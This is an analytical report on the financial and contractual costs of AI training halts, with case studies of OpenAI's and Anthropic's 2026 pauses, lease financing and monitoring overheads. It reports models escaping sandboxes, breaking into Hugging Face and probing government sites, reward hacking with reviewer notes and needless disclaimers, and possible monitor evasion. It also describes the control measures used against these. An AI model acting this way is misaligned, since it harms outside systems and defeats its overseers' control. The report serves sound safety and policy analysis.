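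A cloud company has to pay for its chips and buildings before it receives much rent, and it often borrows the money. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, built its business by signing customers to take-or-pay contracts and borrowing against those contracts to buy the hardware. Anthropic is a customer under a multi-year deal that reports put at $6.8 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A lender can more easily judge whether an AI developer has signed a contract and is likely to honour it than how many chips the developer will want in three years.

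In one of Anthropic's chip leases, a company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, as Cape Fear Advisors describe in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. This company owns the chips and uses Anthropic's rent to repay its lenders. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, guarantees up to $29 billion of the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Broadcom and Google have longer track records and more varied income than Anthropic, so their backing makes the loans cheaper and attracts more investors.

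If the $35 billion loan runs for five years in equal instalments, the leasing company has to repay about $270 million every two weeks, before interest. If Anthropic could stop paying rent during a safety halt, the leasing company would have no other income to cover the repayments, so it would miss them or call on Broadcom to cover them. A lender that foresaw this would charge more or demand a bigger guarantee.

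Some suppliers haven't yet secured financing. Nscale, another cloud company, has promised Anthropic only its best efforts to obtain it, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to a third, Lambda, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a facility. Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that depend on AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with those companies, but if it's even partly true, suppliers like these are poorly placed to offer generous terms.

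SpaceX can offer short notice because it has other income, from rockets and satellite internet, and can use the chips to train its own models. It seems to charge for the flexibility. Anthropic hasn't named the supplier of the expensive short-term computing it used in the third quarter, but Cape Fear Advisors point out that the $5.0 billion bill is almost exactly what SpaceX earned from its largest customer that quarter.

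### Whether a halt would excuse payment

Many commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause. It excuses a party from a duty when an event outside its control, such as a war, a flood or a government order, prevents it from performing.

A voluntary safety halt would almost certainly not release the developer from its compute contracts, because the developer chooses to stop and can still pay. A promise in the developer's published safety policy to halt under certain conditions would make little difference, since the supplier never agreed to share the cost of that promise. The exit clauses in the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts support the same conclusion, because they cover failures by the supplier, and the supplier's chips would still be working and available during a voluntary halt.

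A government order would give a developer a stronger force majeure claim, because the developer doesn't choose it. In November 2026, nonprofits in California asked a court to bar several developers from building more capable systems, EconoTimes reported. If the court agreed, a developer could truthfully say the halt was outside its control. But an order to stop training doesn't prevent the developer from paying rent, and force majeure clauses commonly exclude duties to pay money. The developer could also still use the chips to serve customers.

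American courts sometimes release a party from a contract when an unforeseen event has destroyed the contract's whole point, under a doctrine called frustration of purpose. That would be hard to argue here. The chips have other uses, and because people in the industry have discussed legal limits on training for years, a judge might well find that the parties could have foreseen an order to stop training and written a clause for it.

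The developer's position would be much stronger if the order applied to the supplier. If a government told cloud companies to switch off certain clusters, or forbade them to supply computing for large training runs, the supplier couldn't deliver what it had sold, and the developer would have a good argument for not paying. The supplier might be excused for failing to deliver, but it would lose the rent and still have to repay its lenders. Which company bears the cost of stopping a training run could therefore depend on which one the order addresses. This might matter to a government that wants developers to report problems early, because a developer that expects to bear the whole cost has more reason to keep quiet.

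### Terms that would soften the cost

Some of Anthropic's compute arrangements already allow for short notice or later commitments. The SpaceX contract has a 90-day notice period, and Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. For the data centres it leases directly, Anthropic secures the site and power early but waits to commit to the chips until it knows better what it needs. Waiting helps if the company sees a slowdown coming a year ahead, but not with chips that are already running when a halt begins.

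A developer could sign long contracts for the computing it always needs and short ones for the large training runs it might have to stop. Anthropic instead intends to replace its expensive short-term capacity with long-term capacity as its own sites open. That will lower its normal costs but leave it with less capacity that it can cancel if it halts a run.

Under a deferral clause, the developer would skip some payments during a halt and make them at the end of the contract. The supplier would receive the full amount later, so it would probably need its lenders to agree to a matching delay. Such a clause is possible, but the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums don't provide for this kind of deferral.

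During a halt, Anthropic could borrow to pay its suppliers while it conserved cash. Broadcom offers it a credit line specifically for its rent, and Forlini puts the potential financing at $42 billion. Anthropic would still owe the full rent, so the loan would solve a shortage of cash but wouldn't make the halt cheaper.

If the developer could sublet its idle chips, it might recover most of the rent. In a shortage it could even make a profit, since short-term computing currently sells for more than capacity under multi-year contracts. SpaceX argued to the US financial regulator in June 2026 that it did not depend on Anthropic, writing that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a legal reason to say so, because otherwise it might have had to publish the contracts. Still, Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for chips at short notice suggests that the claim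 was right.

Cloud companies' standard terms usually forbid customers to resell capacity, though a customer as large as Anthropic can negotiate its own. The supplier may not want its customer to become a competitor. It can avoid this by finding the new tenant itself and crediting the original customer with part of the rent. Even then, the developer has to remove its data and models from the machines and the new tenant has to set up its own software, and two weeks isn't long for either. The most likely tenant is also another AI developer, so the halt might speed up a rival's work.

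Long-term gas contracts offer a useful precedent in make-up rights, which let a buyer take gas later that it has already paid for. A buyer might agree to purchase 100 units of gas a year and to pay for at least 80. If it takes only 70 one year, it still pays for 80, which keeps the seller's income steady. It may then take the missing 10 in a later year without paying for them again. The contract usually sets a deadline for this and may require the buyer to take the later year's minimum first.

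This suits gas because the seller can leave it in the ground. Chip-hours can't be stored, so the supplier would have to provide the missing hours from other capacity, which it could otherwise sell. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips loses 33.6 million chip-hours in an idle fortnight, and returning them over the following year would take about 3,800 extra chips. That seems manageable for a large cloud company, particularly if it had rented out the idle chips during the halt and so been paid twice for the same hours. It would be harder for a small supplier whose whole data centre serves one customer.

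No disclosed term in Anthropic's contracts gives it a make-up right of this kind, but the minimums with Google and Amazon might have a similar effect because they apply to spending over many years. Two weeks of the Google minimum is about $630 million, or 0.5% of the total. If the companies settle any shortfall only when the contract ends, Anthropic could buy less during a halt and slightly more over the following years without penalty. If they settle every year, Anthropic would have less time to catch up. Either way, Anthropic could delay purchases only of capacity it has not already reserved.

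**A clause for safety halts.** A contract could also suspend or reduce the rent whenever a halting condition occurs, meaning a finding or event that requires training to stop under the developer's safety policy. The supplier would worry that a developer with too few customers might claim a safety problem to avoid paying rent. To guard against this, the clause could require an outside evaluator or a regulator to confirm the finding first, and it could cap the relief at a few weeks a year. The developer would pay for this protection much like insurance. If it expected to halt for two weeks a year on average, full relief would be worth about 3.8% of the annual rent, or about $1.4 billion a year on the SpaceX agreement at full delivery. The supplier would presumably charge more than that for taking the risk.

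## OpenAI's two training halts in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training twice between July and October 2026. It published very few figures on the cost, but its statements and press coverage show fairly well what stopped and for how long, which is enough for rough estimates.

### The August halt

In July, during an internal test, some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately stopped running any job in its research clusters that let its most capable models execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from 18 August, gives the fullest account of this step and the halt that followed.

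Reinforcement learning (RL) depends on inference, which means running a model to produce output, so a ban on inference with tools also stops much of RL. OpenAI restored a more restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

A separate concern came up in early August, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the most serious level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Fortune reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level until it had worked out further safeguards. Axios describes the requirement as slowing development, which is closer to what OpenAI did.

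OpenAI disclosed in its 18 August post that it had done no RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the halt, its engineers strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. The post doesn't mention any stop to pre-training. According to Fortune, the two-week halt was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

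It's unclear when the two weeks began, and OpenAI did not answer questions about this, according to the Australian newspaper Shepparton News. The post describes the pause in the past tense, so if it was over by 18 August, it began by 4 August, three days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. That conclusion therefore probably didn't trigger the pause, although OpenAI had committed in writing to act on such a conclusion. OpenAI may already have had early results on Astra by then. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made the work more urgent.

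OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, describes it as a run for a future model rather than for Astra. The hold delayed the run's start rather than interrupting it, so OpenAI had no training to repeat. It still hurt OpenAI if it delayed the future model's release.

OpenAI returned to normal gradually. It applied its strictest security standard to Astra and to all other work related to cyber capabilities, and it moved safety and alignment jobs to the better isolated environments first. This order makes sense for finding out whether the model is safe, but it probably means that work to make the model more useful to customers waited longer than two weeks.

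### The September halt

On 20 September, an internal research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it. OpenAI announced a second halt on Friday 25 September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the halt to that model, as does OpenAI's own incident report, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The title of Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, suggests that several other incidents, which involved government websites, caused the halt. Condon reported that OpenAI had disclosed those incidents a few hours before the announcement.

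TechSpot reports that this halt covered training, evaluations, and any use of the most capable models with tools. It was broader than the two-week pause in August, when evaluations continued, but it may still not have included pre-training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed RL and the internal use of its most advanced models.

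Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement and 11 days after the incident. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the work also benefited people outside OpenAI.

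The company also barred internet access during the training of its frontier models. This may add costs that continue after the halt, because training a model to use the web now requires an offline copy or a simulation of it, which OpenAI would have to build and keep up to date.

| | August halt | September halt |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 18 August | 25 September |
| What stopped | RL on the latest models intended for release | RL, evaluations, and use of the most capable models with tools |
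| What was delayed | the largest planned RL run | a fresh run to replace the affected one |
| Length | two weeks for RL, longer for many other jobs | 6 to 11 days |
| Restart | one job at a time | 1 October, made public on 23 October |

### What happened to the runs

TechSpot, citing OpenAI's incident report, writes that the model involved in the September incident will not resume training and that OpenAI plans a new run with better alignment. The Reuters and AP stories don't mention this, so the evidence is one news report's account of OpenAI's document.

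This is a more drastic choice than a rollback. To roll back, engineers have to know roughly when the unwanted behaviour began to pick an earlier checkpoint. If they don't know, or if the tasks encouraged the behaviour from the beginning, no checkpoint from that run is safe to use.

The loss depends on how much OpenAI has to repeat. The incident probably happened during RL, in which case the company can start again from the pre-trained model and lose only the RL. On the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, an RL run that had used a fifth of the chips for 20 days would cost $24 million to repeat. Repeating the pre-training as well would cost far more. However, this was a research model that OpenAI may never have meant to sell, so the delay may not have cost the company any revenue.

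It's unclear what happened to the largest planned run, which OpenAI put on hold in August. Reuters' account of the restart doesn't mention it. The run may have started in the weeks before the September incident or in October with everything else, or OpenAI may have changed or dropped the plan.

This missing detail could easily change the estimate of the total cost. If the run waited until 1 October, it started at least 44 days after the 18 August post, a delay more than three times the two weeks in most headlines. OpenAI's main American rivals are only a few months behind or ahead, so delaying its most ambitious model by six weeks is probably a bigger loss than pausing RL for two.

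### The costs that OpenAI reported

OpenAI's remark about "great cost and delays to frontier research" refers to the effects of meeting its new security standards, including the engineering work of moving jobs to new environments. It confirms that research fell behind, but it isn't an estimate of what the two-week pause cost.

The only dollar figure in the coverage is for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, not for the halts. Experts told Fortune in early August that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing for that investigation. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, and at that rate even $15 million pays for less than three hours.

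That same commitment gives an upper limit on what idle chips could have cost. It comes to about $137 million a day, or about $68 million for research computing if research takes half, as it roughly did in 2025. Two weeks with every research chip idle would then cost $960 million. The August halt stopped much less than that. If the paused RL normally used a tenth of the research chips, those chips cost about $96 million over the two weeks, or $480 million if it used half.

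OpenAI also gave at least some of these chips other work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath that it had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to the new monitoring systems. If the company found work of equal value for 80% of the chips, the loss falls to between $19 million and $96 million. People could disagree about whether alignment research is of equal value. It may bring in no revenue this year, but OpenAI needed some of it before it could restart. Without the halt, the company would have had to take the chips for that research from somewhere else.

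The engineering probably cost less than the chips. At the median pay that Cottier and colleagues used, 300 people working on security for two months would cost about $17 million.

The halt may also have saved OpenAI some money by persuading staff to stay. Several people who had led safety or ethics work at the company left in the period before the halt, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. He can't prove this, but it is plausible, and senior researchers are expensive to replace. An estimate that counts only idle chips would leave out this possible saving.

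### A short halt compared with a lasting overhead

The new monitoring could cost OpenAI more than the halts. Software checks the model's internal activity at every token the model generates and sends anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

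OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% refers only to the inference compute it monitors, and the share varies a lot between jobs. The overhead is smaller than 20% of a whole training run because the monitored compute excludes pre-training and the part of RL in which the trainer adjusts the model's weights.

A one-off halt can be compared with this overhead over a year. If a developer's chips all stand idle for 14 days, it loses 14/365 of its computing for the year, or 3.8%. A 20% overhead costs the same when it applies to about 19% of the year's computing:

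> 3.8% ÷ 20% ≈ 19%

For the hypothetical cluster, which costs $6 million a day or $2.19 billion a year, the comparison looks like this:

| Share of computing under monitoring | Cost of monitoring per year | Same cost as a complete stop of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $22 million | 4 days |
| 10% | $44 million | 7 days |
| 19% | $84 million | 14 days |
| 30% | $131 million | 22 days |
| 50% | $219 million | 37 days |

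These figures favor monitoring because they overstate the cost of a halt, which in practice leaves only some of the chips idle. If the developer finds equally valuable work for 80% of the chips, the two-week halt costs it $16.8 million, and monitoring costs more than that once it covers about 4% of the year's computing.

OpenAI's post doesn't give the share of its computing that the monitoring covers. The requirement applies to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and to all inference with tools for Astra. If that includes customers' use of Astra, the monitored share could grow very large, because serving users took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. If it covers only internal work, the share might be closer to a tenth. A tenth of $50 billion is $5 billion, so the monitoring would still cost $1 billion a year, slightly more than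 two weeks of OpenAI's research computing.

Monitoring can also delay a model, unless the developer adds chips. If generating attempts takes 70% of the computing in an RL run, monitoring adds 14% to the whole run, and a 90-day run on the same chips takes about 103 days. That delay is almost as long as the August pause, and it would recur with every run. In practice, OpenAI would probably spend money on more chips to keep to its schedule.

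False alarms are another recurring cost. When the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On the hypothetical cluster, stopping everything costs $250,000 an hour, so ten two-hour pauses a year would cost $5 million, which is small compared with the overhead itself.

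If long halts became routine, using 20% more inference to avoid most of them would be reasonable. OpenAI stopped RL on its best models for two weeks in the summer and for another 6 to 11 days in September, a total of 20 to 25 days within about three months. At that rate, it would lose 80 to 100 days of this training a year, or 22% to 27% of the year. Two halts are too few to establish a rate, but OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, Condon reports.

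The evidence that monitoring prevents halts is weak so far. In the September incident, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. Reliable detection would ideally let a developer stop only one run, but OpenAI stopped all comparable work, presumably because the same weakness could have affected other runs.

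### Releases, investors and suppliers

OpenAI said in early August that it would slow the release of Astra. A few days later, it said it would still release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), which gave no release date. Two weeks without RL would normally delay a model by about two weeks, unless the developer catches up by using more chips or ending training early. The security work could easily have lengthened the delay.

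The whole delay would be difficult to attribute to the halt, even with an exact release date. OpenAI also had to put its models through a voluntary government review whose details were not public. It might have held Astra back for more testing even if it had never paused training, since it had committed to expanding its tests before the release.

Rivals could have used the time to catch up. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause, and Axios suggested that the two companies might end up on different release schedules. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks. If the two pauses overlapped, OpenAI lost less ground than it would have by pausing alone, though it couldn't have counted on this when it decided to pause.

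Investors' reactions are hard to gauge because OpenAI was not yet a listed company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. A halt just before a public offering could put off investors who worry about growth but reassure those who worry about lawsuits and regulation.

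The best available evidence comes from other companies' share prices. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Nvidia fell by more than 3% on 14 September while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg attributes this to investors beginning to separate companies that need endless spending on AI infrastructure from companies that could profit by cutting it. The price moves came almost four weeks after the August announcement and 11 days before the September one, so neither halt is an obvious cause. Investors seem to have been thinking about a longer, industry-wide slowdown.

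AI shares fell again on 8 October. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes the fall to a report about OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI had resumed training a week earlier but hadn't told the public, so investors who followed the news would have thought the halt was still on. It took a report about revenue to move prices, which suggests that investors cared more about OpenAI's sales than about a pause in its training.

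Suppliers also probably lose very little from halts this short. If OpenAI has take-or-pay contracts like Anthropic's, the cloud companies still receive their minimum payments. Chipmakers sell hardware for data centres that take years to plan, and a two-week halt in RL would not lead anyone to cancel one. The new monitoring might increase demand for chips, since OpenAI now needs more of them to do the same amount of work. Only a halt long enough to change OpenAI's future orders would hurt suppliers.

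### Two readings of the halts

Some observers took the August halt as a real sacrifice. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a positive sign and a possible guide for handling such concerns in future. She argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that this doesn't require a delay of any fixed length. Freedman also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

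A fair amount of evidence supports this view. OpenAI acted on Astra when it merely couldn't rule out critical capabilities, and it held back its largest planned run as well as the one that was easiest to pause. In September it abandoned a run. It did these things in a competitive market, shortly before an expected share sale. Altman told Heath that safety is "more important than any company's momentum". A chief executive would say this anyway, but OpenAI also accepted some delay.

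Others argue that the halts were brief and partial, and that OpenAI alone decided when they ended. Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Product work and smaller training runs continued during the August halt, and OpenAI held its developer conference on 29 September, in the middle of the second halt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and he thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

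His criticism came on 2 September, 18 days before the next incident. That incident does not show that the August halt achieved nothing, because OpenAI was still moving jobs to its new environments and the monitoring raised an alert quickly. But OpenAI had evidently allowed some training to resume before its safeguards were good enough. Ending a halt too early saves a few days of computing but can make a second halt necessary, and in this case OpenAI also lost a run.

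OpenAI also controlled the standard for restarting. When it announced the August halt, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the document that had required it to act. OpenAI had good reason to update it, since most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But a company that can rewrite its halting conditions during a halt can choose conditions it already meets.

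Outsiders had limited means of checking OpenAI's judgement. The company had brought in METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to examine its work. On 22 October they reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified this, according to Reuters.

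The two views can be reconciled. OpenAI probably gave up tens or hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of research computing, along with some time, but it could afford the expense and chose a form of halt that kept most of the company working. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify a model's alignment internally. A developer under more pressure, or with less money, could follow the same procedure and restart much sooner. Outsiders might not notice, since OpenAI had been training again for three weeks before it told them.

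## Anthropic's rollback, freeze and delays in 2026

Anthropic, like OpenAI, told the public about most of its interruptions only afterwards. It disclosed three on 31 August in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): a rollback in February, a freeze on changes to its RL tasks in April, and a pause of some of those tasks in the summer. The fourth, a delay to pre-training, became public with the prospectus in October.

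| Measure | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February rollback | nothing for long, but Anthropic discarded recent training | the same run, from an earlier checkpoint | three days of RL |
| April freeze | changes to RL tasks | training on the existing tasks | about a month |
| Summer pause | higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | the rest of RL | several weeks, longer for some tasks |
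| Pre-training delay | the start of a new base model | other research, and products | more than a month |

### Three days of training thrown away

In February, while training Mythos Preview, one of its Claude models, with reinforcement learning, Anthropic noticed that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic took this as a sign of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the task was supposed to teach.

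Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the tasks so that it wouldn't learn them again, and resumed the run.

At the rate Kahn reported for the first half of 2026, Anthropic's whole research bill for three days was about $160 million. At the corrected rate of $36 million a day, it was $108 million. The run used only part of the research chips, so repeating the three days cost less than that. If the run used between a fifth and a half of the chips, the cost was between $22 million and $54 million. Even this may be too high, because Anthropic's computing bill grew quickly during the year and February was probably cheaper than the average month.

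### Why the loss was only three days

How much training a rollback discards depends on two things:

> discarded training = time until someone notices the problem + gap back to the last clean checkpoint

The second term is small if the developer saves often, and it averaged about 24 minutes in the Ling-1T run. Anthropic therefore probably took nearly all of the three days to notice the problem, and saving more often would hardly have helped.

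To roll back, the developer must have kept a checkpoint from days or weeks earlier. Recovering from a hardware failure takes only the newest checkpoint, so engineers could delete the rest to save space. Keeping them is cheap, though. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up very roughly 14 terabytes, so 60 daily copies would cost around $20,000 a month at ordinary cloud storage prices.

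Late detection is much more expensive. Suppose the hypothetical developer uses a fifth of its cluster, at $1.2 million a day, for a 60-day RL run, and the model picks up a bad habit on day 10. If engineers notice on day 13, they repeat three days of training for $3.6 million. If they notice on day 55, they repeat 45 days for $54 million, and the model comes out more than six weeks late. The release is also close by then, so the developer is most tempted to keep the run and patch the model.

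Anthropic didn't notice until late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from 2025, tended to reward hack. The company has since expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers, which are programs that sort a model's outputs into categories such as "suspicious", to an automated review of every RL task before and during a run.

The February habits were fairly easy to spot because the model wrote them out in plain text. Other problems may be harder to see. Anthropic later found that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, in which case engineers would notice the next problem later and have to discard more training.

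### A month without new tasks

By the spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. An environment consists of a task, the software around it and the rule that decides the reward. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one, and faults accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Several errors in the same software, which had grown messy over time, caused the accidental training on chains of thought.

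In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. The freeze didn't cover training, so runs could continue with their existing environments. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and set a specification that every environment now has to meet. The environments' builders tested and repaired them, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before being used in another run. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

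The freeze probably left few chips idle, but Anthropic lost a month of new tasks, and any model in training that month had a smaller and older set to learn from. The freeze also took staff time. If 200 people spent the month on repairs, then at the median pay Cottier and colleagues used, their time cost $5.5 million, a quarter of the low estimate for the February rollback. Preventing one rollback of that size would save several times that amount. It is harder to say whether the savings would also cover the value of the missing tasks.

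In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model only on faulty environments, using 80 real ones that models had exploited or could have exploited. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to take potentially harmful actions to succeed at its tasks. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that reward hacking in training can cause dangerous behaviour. But only a little over a tenth of the production mix was faulty, so the experimental model probably behaved worse than the production model would have without the freeze.

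The new checks also missed some faulty environments, and human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about others as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that these gaps contributed to the summer's incidents.

### Engineers who changed jobs

In early April, Anthropic began a second, larger effort to protect its systems against attackers and its own models. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left pre-training or RL to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes these moves alongside the summer pause, but the effort began well before the summer's incidents, according to Anthropic's post.

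Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria make it harder for a team to return too early, but a manager can't know in advance when the engineers will be back.

Three months of pay for 150 engineers comes to about $12 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on research computing every eight hours. The features those engineers didn't build may have been worth far more. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. If the missing features reduced that by only 1%, Anthropic lost $163 million, 13 times the engineers' pay.

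Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers slow by the company's standards. He mainly blames models that compared badly with those of rivals, and mentions a possible seasonal dip. Features that never appeared could also have slowed growth, but there's no direct evidence that they did.

The effort reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the model's weights, and the computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran, and the summer's incidents happened during these evaluations.

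In November, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pre-training and inference to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Six weeks of their pay comes to about $4 million. Because these employees make new models more capable, moving them probably slows Anthropic's research more directly than the earlier move of product engineers did. It also makes chips freed by a delay harder to use well, because some of the researchers who would have run experiments on them now do safety work, though that work also needs computing.

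### Several weeks without the riskier tasks

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It paused training its unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It also paused outside partners' tests of those models' hacking abilities and, more briefly, its own. Anthropic's post mentions a training pause only in the higher-risk environments, though Nolan writes that the company paused training of unreleased models, which sounds like a complete stop.

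Anthropic told Axios that it used the time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes. For the tests, it built a classifier that blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The version for reinforcement learning needed extra care, because a model that loses rewards whenever the monitor catches it might learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better.

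By 31 August most RL had resumed. Some environments were still waiting for a person to review them, and others for an improved classifier.

If RL used half of Anthropic's research chips in the third quarter and the higher-risk environments took a tenth of that, three weeks of this work would use about $82 million of computing. Anthropic would lose that much only if the chips stood idle, and they could work on lower-risk tasks in the meantime. More likely, models in training during those weeks got less practice on the paused tasks, and Anthropic had to either add the tasks later in the run or accept a model that was a bit weaker at them.

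### The delay before pre-training

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the company didn't name the model, give the date of the delay, or say whether the delay would postpone the model's release.

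Five weeks later, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. This may well be the delay in the prospectus, since both lasted more than a month and were meant to protect the weights. But the prospectus reported a delay that had already happened, and it came out before the November run was due to finish its first week. Anthropic could have been describing a decision it had just made, or an earlier delay, perhaps from the spring, when it was restricting access to the weights. If there were two delays, they add up to more than ten weeks.

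The later delay is better documented. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the delay applies to pre-training the next model and that other research continues. Customers can still use the current models.

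Some coverage confuses this with delays to finished models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a postponed release. Anthropic also held back some releases until it had better classifiers against misuse, and limited its staff's use of one new model while testing it further. Amodei calls these "costly delays", but they interrupt sales and internal use rather than training.

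At the third-quarter rate of $107 million a day, six weeks of Anthropic's total computing cost about $4.5 billion. If the new run would have used a fifth to a half of that, the chips set aside for it cost $900 million to $2.2 billion. Because Anthropic planned the delay, it had time to find other uses for them. If it found equally valuable work for 80% of the chips, it lost $180 million to $450 million.

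The later release could cost more. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day. A new model that increased sales by 10% would bring in about $780 million over six weeks. Anthropic would get some of this revenue later, but would lose some permanently if customers went elsewhere.

Six weeks could be half or more of Anthropic's lead over its American rivals, which are only a few months behind. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei also writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

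This delay is unusual because better protection against theft also preserves the lead. Whoever steals the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. If a Chinese company was a year behind and could catch up at once by stealing them, a six-week delay would make up for the lead lost to that company if it reduced the chance of theft by about 12 percentage points. If the company was only six months behind, the reduction would have to be about 23 points. This calculation is crude because a thief would still need chips to run the model and people who understood it. It also ignores American rivals, who are unlikely to steal the weights but gain six weeks anyway.

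Anthropic also plans a recurring delay. Lotz reports that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. No chips have to stand idle during the wait, but researchers have to work with an older model.

### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its capability gains compared with competitors, and may affect its revenue growth and results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Radar Digital reports a similar warning that interruptions for security may delay revenue and harm the company's competitive position. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors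 can usually learn little from such warnings about what a company expects. Anthropic's warning is more informative than most because the company could cite a delay it had chosen.

Shareholders who object to such delays can't easily prevent them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. On other matters, Anthropic says, the co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and to pay staff in stock.

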